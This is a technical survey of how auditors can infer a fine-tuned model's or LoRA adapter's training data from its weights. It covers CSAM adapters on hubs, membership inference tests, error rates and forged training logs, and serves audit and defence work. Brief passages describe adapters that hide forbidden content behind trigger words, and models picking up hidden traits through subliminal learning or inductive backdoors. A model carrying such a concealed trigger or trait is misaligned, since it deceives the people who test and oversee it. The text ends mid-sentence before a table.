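# Inferring what data an open-weight fine-tune was trained on

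## What an auditor has and what the audit must establish

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download and run because its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, are public. People often train such a model further on a smaller collection of text or images and share the result on a public hub such as Hugging Face or CivitAI, but they usually keep the collection private. An auditor examines the shared file and the original model to try to work out whether the trainer used material that the law, a licence or the hub's rules forbid.

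Suppose a user uploads an add-on for an image generator, a file of a few megabytes described only as "realistic portraits", and the hub must decide whether the user trained it on images of child abuse. Such files exist, and the Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) records 202 custom models on one dark web forum in December 2025, some built to reproduce the likeness of identified victims. The description is little help because the uploader writes it. In *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026) collected the descriptions and file headers of 63,288 image add-ons from one large hub. Only 21% included a detailed training record, and another 45% gave little more than the starting model, the length of training and a trigger word. Many other models also lack documentation. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale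 and Kleinberg (2025) counted 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found that a third had no model card, the page on which a maker describes a model.

The hub also cannot run the add-on and look at the pictures. Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation without Generation* that attempting to generate such images is unlawful in several jurisdictions, including the United States, whatever the tester's intent. The hub can therefore examine only the file itself.

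### What the file contains

The base model is the published model that a trainer starts from. Fine-tuning continues its training on a smaller dataset, and the result is a fine-tune. Full fine-tuning can change every parameter, so the new file is as large as the old one. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which produces a much smaller file called an adapter.

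A layer of a neural network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, W₀. LoRA leaves W₀ as it is and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is the change to the layer:

W = W₀ + ΔW, with ΔW = BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B is d × r and A is r × k, where the rank r is a small number the trainer picks. The layer now returns W₀x + BAx for an input x. Hu and colleagues also multiply BAx by a constant, α/r, which sets its strength. B starts at zero, so the model behaves exactly like the base model when training begins. The fine-tuning run therefore produces everything in the final BA, though A's random starting values also affect the result.

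A 4096 × 4096 layer has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, B and A have 65,536 each, or 131,072 together, which is one for every 128 in the original. At two bytes a weight, they take up 256 kilobytes instead of 32 megabytes, so an adapter that covers a few dozen layers fits into a few megabytes. Rank 16 is also the most common choice, used in 47.4% of the image adapters whose rank Africa and colleagues could read. Whatever the dataset, BA at this rank can change the layer's output in at most 16 independent directions.

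A trainer can also add BA to W₀ and publish the sum as a merged model, which is as large as the base and does not store B and A separately. An auditor who has the exact base model can subtract it to recover the weight difference ΔW, apart from rounding error. The same subtraction works for a full fine-tune. The auditor cannot recover the original B and A from ΔW, because many pairs of matrices have the same product. If the auditor subtracts the wrong base model, the result combines the changes from fine-tuning with the difference between the two bases.

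Hugging Face lets uploaders record a model's parent and how the model was derived from it, and Laufer and colleagues built family trees from those records. The trees include fine-tunes, adapters, quantizations (copies with the weights rounded to fewer bits) and merges. A merge on a hub is usually a blend of several models. This is harder to audit than a single adapter folded into its base, because the weight difference mixes the traces of several datasets.

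### Prohibited data

The rules that prohibit certain training data vary considerably in how binding they are. Some are criminal law, some are contract terms, and the rule against training on test questions is mostly good scientific practice.

- Child sexual abuse material (CSAM): possession is a crime in most countries, and Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025), in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, count its use in training among the ways in which synthetic images victimise real children again.
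- Intimate images without consent: the people shown never agreed to the use, and the resulting model can make more such images of them.
- Private records, such as medical or financial files: the people concerned gave them for another purpose, and a model can memorise and repeat them.
- Copyrighted works: the owner may not have licensed them for training, and countries differ on when a trainer needs a licence.
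- Benchmark test sets: a model that has practised on the exam questions gets a score that no longer measures its ability.
- Outputs of another company's model: terms of service often forbid customers to train competing models on them.
- Hazardous biological data: a model trained on it could help someone make or modify a dangerous pathogen.

### Record, dataset or kind of content

Membership inference tests whether a model was trained on a particular record, such as a patient's medical file. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a game. A challenger trains a model on a dataset, then tosses a coin to decide whether to give the player a record from the training set or a fresh one from the same source. The player must say which it is. When the model is a fine-tune, its base model may already have been trained on the record, so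 evidence that the model has been trained on it does not by itself show that the fine-tuner used it.

A newspaper with an archive of 50,000 articles has a different question, which is whether the trainer used this dataset. Dataset inference combines the weak signals from many records, so a test that is barely better than guessing on one article may become convincing over thousands. It needs a held-out set of comparable records that the trainer certainly did not use. A poorly chosen set invalidates the test, because the result may reflect some other difference between the two groups. *LoRA-Leak* (Ran, He and colleagues, 2025) cites studies that compared texts from before a model's cut-off date with later texts, where a classifier could tell the two groups apart without any access to the model.

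The hub in the opening case wants to know whether the trainer used this kind of content, not whether the trainer used particular images. Suriyakumar and colleagues express the question as a label for each adapter, which is 1 if the trainer fine-tuned it directly on data from a harmful category and 0 otherwise. The auditor must predict the label from the adapter and the base model, without seeing the data or any output. Carlini and colleagues treat inferring a property of the training set as separate from membership inference.

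Answering one of these questions rarely answers another. A hub could show that an adapter's trainer used none of the abuse images in a police database without learning whether the trainer used images the police have never seen. Strong evidence that someone trained a model on medical notes does not show whose notes they were, so a hospital that wants to bring a complaint has to check its own records.

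### Training data is not capability

All three questions are about what the model was fine-tuned on, which is separate from what it can do. People easily confuse the two because a model usually gets good at something by training on it.

A fine-tuned model's capability may already have been in the base model. Africa and colleagues cite work showing that some unmodified image generators can already produce CSAM unintentionally. A capability may also come from combining harmless data. Cretu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, note that image models may be able to combine in one picture several concepts that appear only separately in their training data. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) shows that language models can similarly piece together information that no single training document states. In *Weird generalization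 and inductive backdoors*, researchers fine-tuned a model on 90 personal details that match Hitler's biography, each of them harmless and none enough by itself to identify him. The model took on a Hitler persona and became broadly misaligned. An auditor who saw only this behaviour would wrongly guess that the training data was extremist.

Training data can also change a model's behaviour without having any visible connection to it. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) told a "teacher" model to love an animal, had it continue lists of three-digit numbers, and discarded every answer that contained anything but numbers. They then fine-tuned a second copy of the model on the lists. With wolves as the animal and an adapter of rank 32, the second copy mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers to questions about animal preferences, up from 8.9% before fine-tuning.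 The effect is fragile, since the rate fell to 12.9% when the researchers removed the system prompt used in training, and the effect vanished under full fine-tuning. But it did appear in adapters, which people upload to model hubs in large numbers.

An adapter can also be trained on forbidden data without showing it in testing. A trainer can tie the forbidden content to a rare trigger word, so that the adapter behaves normally for anyone who does not know the word. A few forbidden items among thousands may also not produce any skill that a tester would notice.

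Suriyakumar and colleagues add that an adapter's capability also depends on how people use the file and what they combine it with, so they ask the narrower question about direct fine-tuning. A hub can refuse an adapter for what it does, whatever its history, but an accusation that somebody trained on a particular hospital's files needs evidence about the data.

### What the auditor may hold

An auditor has at least the adapter and its base model. Ran and colleagues observe that the adapter's metadata or model card typically names the base, because the adapter does not work without it. An auditor with both can run them, read every internal value and compute gradients, but does not know the trainer's settings or even the subject of the data. The base model also helps in membership tests, which try to determine whether a given example was in the training data. When Ran and colleagues compared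 the fine-tune's score on each medical exam question with the base model's, the result of their best membership test rose from 0.689 to 0.775, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect.

The questions an auditor can investigate also depend on whether it has candidate data. Patients, publishers and benchmark authors have the records they are worried about. A hub that screens for CSAM normally has no candidate data, because only bodies with legal permission, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, may keep the images.

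Some auditors also have comparison models, which are fine-tunes of the same base model with known training data. Auditors can use these to measure how clean models score and to train a classifier. They can make comparison models for harmless subjects at will, and Africa and colleagues trained 957 for their main benchmark. Genuine offending adapters are scarce. Suriyakumar and colleagues obtained access through authorised bodies to 18, 34 and 74 CSAM adapters for three image generators. With 18 cases, each miss lowers the measured detection rate by more than five percentage points.

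Training records (logs, settings or the dataset itself) would make much of the inference unnecessary if the auditor could trust them. But the uploader supplies these records and can strip them from the file. Even full disclosure would not complete the audit, because reliably detecting CSAM in training data is listed as an unsolved technical problem in a British protocol for developers and hosting platforms, which the UK AI Security Institute describes.

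### Counting errors

Nearly every test in this field produces a score, and the auditor flags whatever scores above a threshold. Imagine a test on 1,100 adapters whose history the auditor knows:

| | Trained on prohibited data | Clean |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 60 | 50 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 950 |
| Total | 100 | 1,000 |

The true-positive rate is the share of genuine cases that the test flags, here 60 of 100, or 60%. The false-positive rate is the share of clean adapters that it wrongly flags, here 50 of 1,000, or 5%. Both fall as the auditor raises the threshold. AUC, the area under the curve that plots one rate against the other, summarizes the test's performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a random genuine case scores higher than a random clean adapter, calculated here over 100,000 pairs, with ties counted as half.

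Now suppose that the 50 wrongly flagged adapters score above every genuine case, and the other 950 clean adapters score below them all. The test orders 95% of the pairs correctly, so its AUC is 0.95. But a hub that tolerates a false-positive rate of only 1% must set the threshold so that at most ten clean adapters score above it. At that threshold, the test catches none of the genuine cases despite its high AUC.

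Real tests fail in the same way, though less completely. Carlini and colleagues tried a simple membership test on an image classifier, which called a record a member if the model's error on it was low. The test was right 60% of the time on an even mix of members and non-members. At a false-positive rate of 0.1% it found 0% of the members, because some pictures are easy for any model and have very low error even if they weren't in the training data. The same test was very good at ruling records out, as every record in the 1% with the highest error was a non-member.

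*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) reports both AUC and detection rates at low false-positive rates for adapters. On news articles, its test scored nearly the same AUC against LoRA fine-tunes of GPT-2-XL (0.835) and Llama-2 (0.840). But at a 1% false-positive rate, it found 7.7% of the training records for GPT-2-XL and 17.6% for Llama-2. At 0.1%, it found 1.1% and 4.3%, respectively.

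AUC can even rank two results in the wrong order for an auditor's purposes. *Leaky Students* (2026) tests models trained by distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher. On fully fine-tuned students, its attack had a higher AUC for mathematics (0.916) than for code (0.847), but at a 1% false positive rate it found slightly fewer of the mathematics records (41.8%) than of the code records (43.4%). On students trained with LoRA, the same two measures were 0.787 and 26.8% for medical questions, and 0.646 and 9.8% for mathematics. The share of records found for the medical adapter was more than three times the share found for the GPT-2-XL adapter, even though the medical adapter's AUC was lower.

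An AUC published alone, like the 0.775 from Ran and colleagues, therefore doesn't show how many records an auditor could confidently identify as training data. Ran and colleagues also tested only 512 non-members at a time, so a 1% false-positive rate would correspond to about five records, and a 0.1% rate to about half a record.

Membership studies report false-positive rates per record, but a hub has to decide about whole adapters. If an auditor checks 1,000 candidate records against an adapter whose trainer used none of them, a test with a 1% false-positive rate will flag about ten. The auditor therefore needs to know how many flags a clean adapter would produce before treating a handful as evidence against the trainer. If offending adapters are rare, most flagged adapters can be innocent even when the false-positive rate per adapter is low.

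## What a trained model can prove about its data in theory

Measuring a test's false-positive rate requires models known not to have been trained on the data in question. Researchers who train their own models have plenty of these, but an auditor examining an uploaded fine-tune has only that model, and whether it was trained on the data is what is in dispute. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that an outsider in this position usually cannot estimate the test's false-positive rate, and that a result without one should not convince a judge.

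### The missing comparison

Zhang and colleagues set up the accusation as a hypothesis test. Imagine that a developer has collected a dataset D that includes a record x, tosses a coin, and deletes x if the coin shows heads. The developer then trains a model f. Under the null hypothesis f comes from D without x, and under the alternative it comes from D with x. The auditor computes some statistic T(f, x), for instance the model's error on x, and rejects the null hypothesis if the value falls in a region S chosen in advance. The false-positive rate is then

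FPR = Pr[T(f, x) ∈ S], over models f trained on D without x

This formula keeps the record fixed and varies the model, so to estimate the rate, the auditor would have to train many models on D without x and count how many the test flags as trained on x. Zhang and colleagues are concerned with large commercial models, where an outsider knows neither D nor the training procedure and could not pay for the runs anyway.

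Adapters take less compute to train, but the auditor still does not know the rest of D or the trainer's settings. The base model is a poor substitute for an adapter trained on D without x, because it lacks all of the fine-tuning data, not just x. An adapter trained on 200 portraits will usually fit a 201st portrait better than the base model does, even if the trainer never used that portrait.

In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in practice. They reran the final 50-billion-token stage of pretraining for OLMo 2 1B, a small language model whose developer publishes its data and the order in which it was used in training. They formed 7,814 matched pairs of documents, randomly chose which document of each pair to insert, and compared the result with the developer's own run, which used otherwise identical data. Even with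 this near-perfect reference, they detected only 3.8% to 31.4% of single documents at a 1% false-positive rate, depending on how they scored documents and set thresholds. Whole collections were much easier to detect, with 13 pairs giving an 80% chance of detection at a 5% false-positive rate. They needed 14 pairs when the reference run used a different random seed, and 87 when they had only the checkpoint from before the stage, which is the case closest to that of an auditor whose only reference is the base model.

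### Substitutes for the null hypothesis

Most researchers make up for the missing models by running the test on records that the trainer certainly did not use and reporting how often it flags them. This varies the record and keeps the model fixed, but a false-positive rate for x should be measured by keeping x fixed and varying the model. Zhang and colleagues give a small example of how wrong the measured rate can be. Suppose that models trained without x have an error of 0 on x half the time and 1 the other half, while their error on every other unused record is always 1. A test that flags a record whenever the error is below 0.5 will wrongly flag x for half of these models, but its measured false-positive rate on the other records will be zero.

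Choosing the comparison records is also a problem. A model cannot have trained on texts written after its cut-off date, but those texts differ from older ones, so their scores can't be used to establish what is normal for x. Zhang and colleagues think this problem defeats future attacks as well as current ones, because even better attacks would need a valid comparison group.

Some researchers reduce the mismatch by comparing material from just before and just after the cut-off. One team took arXiv papers from the month on either side of February 2023, the cut-off of the language model OpenLLaMA, and simple classifiers could not tell the two groups apart. Zhang and colleagues accept that this helps, but it works only for material published near the cut-off, and published cut-off dates are not always accurate. If the developer collected its papers a year earlier, the test finds nothing, because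 none of the candidates is in the training set even though thousands of older papers are. The only certain cut-off for an adapter is its upload date.

Authors can also compare the probability a model assigns to a published text with the probability it assigns to unpublished drafts. Final versions tend to be better than drafts, which already biases the comparison, and publication also changes what else is on the internet. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling drew her hero's name at random and could as easily have written about Leo Osborne. A developer then removes every excerpt of the books from its training data. The model will still assign a higher probability to the Harry Potter version because it was trained on encyclopaedia pages, reviews and fan sites about the books, so the test will falsely indicate that the developer trained on the books themselves. This objection is weaker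 for a hospital's private notes, which nobody quotes, but the hospital would still have to show that the records it compares were equally likely to reach the trainer.

A later paper, *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (2025), aims to limit a different error rate, the share of flagged records that were not in the training data. This is closer to what an auditor needs. But the method judges each record by how well it fits a distribution of known non-members, so the same doubts about where those non-members came from still apply.

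### Tests with a calculable error rate

Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence: random marks that the owner planted before publication, watermarks in the text, and long passages that the model reproduces word for word.

Planted marks allow a known limit on the false-positive rate because the data's owner draws them at random. Suppose a publisher adds a random nine-digit number to an article, and nobody copies the number elsewhere. If the trainer never used the article, the model doesn't depend on which of the billion possible numbers the publisher drew. The chance that the true number is among the k numbers to which the model assigns the highest probability is then at most k divided by a billion, whatever the model and its other training data. Counting a true number in the top ten million as evidence of training therefore gives a false-positive rate of at most 1%, without retraining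 any model. Watermarks work in much the same way, using a randomly drawn key.

For word-for-word reproduction, Zhang and colleagues bound the false-positive rate at roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations. Nobody can count plausible continuations exactly, but there are an enormous number for several sentences of unusual prose. Someone auditing a fine-tune should also try the prompt on the base model, which may have already memorised the passage.

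None of this helps a hub that screens for child abuse images, because it has no planted marks to look for and cannot lawfully generate the images. Zhang and colleagues do consider membership tests sound when researchers control the data and can retrain the model with and without a given record, as in most laboratory experiments. The error rates from those experiments hold for the models and datasets tested, so an auditor who applies them to an uploaded file has to argue that it is similar enough to those models.

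### A ceiling on every membership test

Suppose the auditor could somehow sample from the null hypothesis. There may still be a limit on what any test could find, and the trainer can set that limit in advance. Differential privacy is a property of a randomised training procedure M. It requires that for any two datasets S and S′ that differ in one record, and any set O of possible resulting models,

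Pr[M(S) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(S′) ∈ O] + δ

Here ε and δ are numbers that the trainer picks, and smaller ones mean more privacy. Now let O be the set of all models that a given test would flag, and let S be the dataset that contains the disputed record. The left side becomes the test's true-positive rate and the probability on the right becomes its false-positive rate. *That which we call private* (2019) states the result:

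TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

With ε = 1, δ = 0 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the true-positive rate is at most 2.718 × 0.1%, or about 0.27%. On average, a test at this limit would flag about 27 of 10,000 records that the trainer used and 10 of 10,000 that the trainer did not use. The limit applies even to an auditor with every weight and unlimited computing power.

The limit also applies to how much an auditor should change their belief that a record was in the training data. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) shows that with ε = 1, an auditor who starts at 50% confidence can end at no more than 73%. By the same formula, an auditor who starts at 1% can reach only 2.7%.

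The ceiling exists only if the trainer used a differentially private method, and strong privacy tends to make the model worse. Trainers who do use such methods often settle for a large ε. At ε = 8, the factor e^ε is about 2,981, so at a false-positive rate of 0.1% the bound is nearly 300%, which rules out nothing. In the opposite direction, *A Simple Presentation of Robust Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) shows that if n random vectors have enough dimensions relative to n, an accurate published estimate of their average cannot be differentially private, and a test can trace who was in the data. The theorem does not cover neural networks, so neither privacy nor detection is guaranteed for an ordinary adapter.

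The definition also protects one record at a time. If two datasets differ in k records, applying the inequality k times (with δ = 0) replaces e^ε with e^(kε). At ε = 1 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, seven records push the bound above 100%. A trainer could therefore hide almost perfectly whether any one patient's record was used and still leave clear evidence that the archive was used.

### Innocent datasets that fit the same weights

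A trainer accused of using certain data may present a different dataset and claim that the model was trained on that instead. An auditor cannot always identify the true dataset from the weights alone. There are far more possible 100-megabyte datasets than possible four-megabyte adapters, so even under one fixed training recipe, many datasets must produce exactly the same adapter. However, nearly all of those datasets would be noise, and no auditor would believe that the model was trained on them.

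*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) showed that the problem also arises with realistic data. The paper studies unlearning, in which a company claims to have removed someone's record from a model. Each training step moves the weights by the average of the updates from a small batch of examples. If σ² is the variance of the update from a single example, the chance that a batch of b examples gives an update further than t from the overall mean is at most σ²/(bt²). Large batches from the same source therefore produce similar updates, and a trainer can swap a batch that contains a given record x for one that does not. Thudi and colleagues prove that a trainer with free choice of batch size and unlimited fresh data can find a training set that shares no records with the original and still matches every step to within any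 nonzero tolerance.

Thudi and colleagues aimed this at proofs of learning, which *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) introduced. A proof of learning is a log of the batches and intermediate weights, which a verifier checks by recomputing steps. In an experiment with a small network and MNIST images of handwritten digits, Thudi and colleagues replaced batches containing a chosen image and got errors of about 10⁻⁶ per step at best. They concluded that an auditor can verify how somebody trained a model but cannot determine this from the weights. They also warned that stricter checks might catch their forgeries.

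Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, used the method to defend against membership claims. They produced valid logs that omitted the disputed record for at least 98.8% of MNIST images and 87.8% of images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. This gives the owner deniability but does not raise the test's false-positive rate, which applies to models honestly trained without x. Kong and colleagues instead imitated a run that had included x, by choosing the best of 200 candidate batches at a step.

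Their method also fails for outliers. In logistic regression, the update from a record is a multiple of the record itself. If all the other records lie in one plane and x lies outside it, they can't move the weights in the direction that x did. A single prohibited record in an otherwise permitted dataset may well be this sort of outlier, which would make its effect the hardest to attribute to other records.

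It is doubtful that forged logs would fool a careful verifier. Recomputing an honest step on another graphics card gives slightly different numbers, and a forgery goes undetected only if its error is no larger than those differences. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured both kinds of error. When they replaced a whole batch, the forgery's error was at least 10,000 times the largest honest error at two common levels of numerical precision, and about 100 times at a coarser one. Replacing one example in a batch of 100 at the coarser precision sometimes reduced the error to the honest level, but not consistently across training. Their largest model had 5.7 million parameters, so the margins for modern models are unknown.

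Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) add in *The Measure of Deception* that only a vanishingly small part of the space of possible data can stand in for a given data point. They infer that forgers must use odd-looking examples, which a statistical check of the claimed batches could expose. A small volume makes an accidental match unlikely, but a forger searches for one deliberately. Their first theorem shows that, for well-behaved loss functions, replacing an example with one that has a nearly matching gradient leaves the final weights almost unchanged, even if the two examples look nothing alike.

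All these replies require the verifier to have the log. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proves that publicly checkable random batches further limit the trainer's ability to cheat, because a dataset of 60,000 records in batches of 100 then offers only 600 batches per pass to choose from. But the trainer has to agree to this before training starts, and a hub normally receives only the final weights. If the uploader names an innocent dataset, the hub can retrain on it, but small numerical differences build up over a run, so even an honest uploader's weights may not match the result. A trainer who lies about the dataset therefore doesn't need to forge anything.

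### Particular records and kinds of content

The proof by Thudi and colleagues assumes that both datasets come from the same source, and Kong and colleagues' method fails when the replacement data is too different. The plausible alternatives therefore closely resemble the real data; for example, one patient's notes might replace another's. None of these works shows how to find ordinary landscape photographs that would reproduce an adapter trained on abuse images.

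Similar records also make a membership score harder to interpret. In *What Really is a Member?*, Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2025) ask whether a paraphrase of a training sentence should count as a member, and suggest reading a high score as a sign that the trainer used the record or something near it. Banaei and colleagues found that scientific papers they had never inserted still became more likely under the new model, by 0.0421 nats per token (a unit of log-likelihood), while inserting a paper added only another 0.0232. The larger effect makes it harder to prove that the trainer used one particular paper, but it is evidence that the trainer used scientific papers at all. *WARP* (2026) estimates the mix of domains in a fine-tune's data from the model's weights.

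The null hypothesis here, that the trainer used none of the prohibited kind of content, is also easier to approximate, because the auditor can train adapters on harmless subjects and use them as the comparison group. The model varies, as Zhang and colleagues require. Their objection to mismatched comparison groups still applies, because a test that wrongly flags 1% of one laboratory's adapters, all made with similar settings, may wrongly flag a much larger share of those that strangers upload.

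## Controlled tests on single records

In a laboratory, researchers can create the held-out set that an outside auditor lacks. They split a collection of records at random, fine-tune a model on one part and keep the rest out of training. Because chance alone decided which records went where, any consistent difference in the model's scores on the two groups comes from training.

### Scoring one record

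A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 0.1 means a probability of about 90%, and a loss of 5 means less than 1%. Training lowers the loss on the training records, so the simplest membership score is the record's average loss L with the sign reversed:

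S_loss(x) = −L(x; fine-tune)

This score also flags text that any model finds easy. The base-referenced score corrects for that by measuring how much fine-tuning lowered the loss:

S_ref(x) = L(x; base) − L(x; fine-tune)

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether someone trained a medical fine-tune on the note "Patient reports ringing in left ear". The losses below are invented, and each word counts as one token.

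| Word | Loss under base | Loss under fine-tune | Reduction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Patient | 4.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| reports | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| ringing | 5.5 | 5.1 | 0.4 |
| in | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| left | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| ear | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average | 2.5 | 1.8 | 0.7 |

The disputed note's loss score is −1.8 and its base-referenced score is 0.7. To set a threshold, the hospital can score 1,000 comparable notes that the trainer could not have used. If ten of them have base-referenced scores of 1.1 or more, a threshold of 1.1 gives a false-positive rate of 1% on those notes. The test would not flag the disputed note, because 0.7 is below that threshold. A stock phrase such as "No known drug allergies" might have a loss of 0.3 under both the base model and the fine-tune. Its loss score would look very suspicious, but its base-referenced score would be zero.

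Min-K% averages the log-probabilities of only the least likely tokens, on the theory that a model rarely gives any word in a training record a very low probability. For the two least likely words in the note, "ringing" and "left", the score is −3.5. Min-K%++ also accounts for the model's uncertainty at each position. It takes each token's log-probability, subtracts the average log-probability of the possible next tokens, divides by their standard deviation, and then averages the lowest results. If the average at "ringing" is −4.5 and the standard deviation is 1.5, the word's log-probability of −5.1 becomes −0.4, which is unremarkable. If the model had instead been confident of another word, with an average of −0.3 and a standard deviation of 1.0, the same −5.1 would become −4.8. An auditor can also compute either score under the base model and subtract it from the fine-tune's score.

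Most of the reduction in the example comes from "Patient", a word that fine-tuning on any medical notes would make more likely. Chen, Du and colleagues measured this effect in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026), using a 2.8-billion-parameter model they had fine-tuned on 10,000 synthetic lessons. The average loss fell by 0.393 per token on the training texts and by 0.331, about 84% as much, on held-out texts from the same source. The tokens with the largest reductions were about equally common in both groups. The groups differed most clearly in the tokens that fine-tuning had made less likely, whose probability fell less in the training texts.

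Chen and colleagues therefore slide short windows along the text and calculate the share of windows in which the fine-tune has the lower loss. With windows of three words, "Patient" affects only one of the note's four windows, however much its loss falls. Across eleven datasets, this test detected an average of 14.6% of training records at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 5.2% for the best earlier test.

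### The likelihood-ratio attack

The base model shows how hard a record was before fine-tuning, but not how much a model trained on similar records would have improved on it. Carlini and colleagues estimate this by training comparison models, half of them with the record and half without. They take the probability p that each model gives to the correct answer and convert it to φ = log(p / (1 − p)), which roughly follows a normal curve. They fit one curve to each group and compute

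Λ = (density of the observed φ among models trained with x) / (density of the observed φ among models trained without x)

Suppose models trained without the record average 1.0, models trained with it average 2.5, and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.5. If the suspect model scores 2.3, Λ is about 27, which strongly favours membership. For an easier record, the averages might be 2.2 and 2.4. A score of 2.3 would then give Λ = 1, which is no evidence either way.

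The method is based on the Neyman–Pearson lemma, under which no test finds more true cases at a given false-positive rate than one using the exact likelihood ratio. Carlini and colleagues only approximate that ratio, but at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, their attack still found 8.4% of the training images for CIFAR-10 and 27.6% for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with more categories. The plain loss test found none for either dataset. On a small language model, the attack found only 1.4% of the training sentences.

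The main drawback is the computation needed to train the comparison models. Carlini and colleagues trained 256 for most datasets and 64 for the largest. One set of models can be used to test many records if each record is in half of the training sets, but new candidates require new models. A version that needs less computation uses only models trained ahead of time without the candidates, and estimates how often such a model would score as high as the suspect. In the example above, this would happen about 0.5% of the time. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, this version found at most a fifth fewer training records than the full one.

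Using adapters reduces the compute needed to train comparison models. Each fine-tuning run by Ilić and colleagues, including its evaluation, took under an hour on one high-end graphics card, so 256 comparison adapters of that size would take at most 256 hours. That may be practical for a lawsuit but not for every file on a hub. The missing-comparison problem also remains, because the auditor must find similar data and guess the trainer's settings.

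Ran and colleagues tested an alternative that needs much less compute and uses a single comparison model. For adapters trained on news, they tried a model fine-tuned on another news collection, a model fine-tuned on text generated by the suspect model, and the unmodified base model. The base model was generally the best of the three, and their strongest test did worse with either of the others than with no comparison model at all.

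### Fifteen tests on adapters

Ran and colleagues made the broadest comparison of membership tests on adapters, with ten existing tests and five new ones that add the base model as a reference. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), Pythia-2.8B and Llama-2 7B. Each fine-tune used 10,000 news articles from AG News, 10,000 chatbot conversations from OpenAssistant or 8,000 medical exam questions from MedQA. They trained rank-4 adapters on all the linear layers for three passes through the data. For each dataset, they tested 512 training records and 512 held-out records.

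The AUCs for Llama-2 were:

| Score | AG News | OpenAssistant | MedQA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Loss | 0.648 | 0.530 | 0.600 |
| Loss, base-referenced | 0.705 | 0.583 | 0.609 |
| Min-K% | 0.664 | 0.550 | 0.635 |
| Min-K%, base-referenced | 0.731 | 0.595 | 0.674 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.735 | 0.687 | 0.689 |
| Min-K%++, base-referenced | 0.765 | 0.721 | 0.775 |

The remaining tests used other signals, such as the size of the gradient (how strongly training on the record would change the weights), or how much the loss rises after rewording the record or adding noise to the weights. None did better on Llama-2 than the test in the last row. The best results were lower for Pythia (0.643 to 0.721) and lower still for GPT-2 (0.546 to 0.603).

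The number of epochs made a large difference to the results. As training continued, the model overfit: loss on the training records kept falling, while loss on held-out records fell at first and then rose. Every test improved as the gap between the two losses grew, and after ten epochs the best AUCs approached 1.0, especially for Llama-2. Ran and colleagues treat three epochs as the realistic case, because a trainer who wants a useful model will stop near the lowest held-out loss. Hobbyists may train for longer, and an auditor often can't tell from the model file how long training lasted.

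Tests can detect training records even when the average gap between training and held-out loss is small. On the chatbot conversations, Llama-2's held-out loss after three epochs was only 0.007 above its training loss, yet the best AUC was 0.721. When overfitting was severe on this dataset, the base model became less useful as a reference, and tests that didn't use it outperformed those that did.

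The choice of which layers to fine-tune matters about as much as the choice of test. Each block of a language model has attention layers, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. In Llama-2, the feed-forward "up" and "gate" layers expand the data and a "down" layer compresses it again. On the news data, the best AUC fell from 0.765 to 0.620 when Ran and colleagues left out the up and gate layers, and to 0.597 when they trained only the query, key and value layers used in attention. They adjusted the rank to keep the number of trained weights about the same, so the drop is not just due to a smaller adapter. An auditor can see which layers an adapter changes, and so can judge before testing whether a negative result would mean much.

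### Detection at low false-positive rates

The 512 held-out records that Ran and colleagues used are too few to establish a very low false-positive rate. Even a test that flagged none of them could have a false-positive rate of nearly 0.6%, at 95% confidence. An auditor would need about 3,000 held-out records with no false flags to support a claim of 0.1%.

Ilić and colleagues used 10,000 held-out records, enough to roughly measure a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Ten false flags among 10,000 are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.18%. Their experiments also suggest how many training records a test with an AUC like those in the table can find. On adapters, their tests with AUCs between 0.75 and 0.79 found 4.9% to 10.7% of the training records at a 1% false-positive rate. In one case, the base-referenced loss score had a higher AUC, 0.844, but found only 3.8%.

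Their own test uses only positions where the fine-tune's top prediction is wrong. Training changes little when a model already predicts a token confidently, but when the model is wrong, it sharply raises the correct token's probability, even if another token stays ahead. The test divides the sum of the increases in log-probability at these positions, relative to the base model, by the sum of the decreases. On adapters trained from Llama-2, it identified 46.7% of AG News records at a 1% false-positive rate, but only 9.4% for encyclopaedia text. On an adapter for computer code, it identified 38.8%. The researchers report that the results carry over to newer models, including Gemma-3-1B and Qwen3-14B.

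The method of fine-tuning made an even larger difference than the dataset. These are the shares of training records from XSum, another news collection, that the test found:

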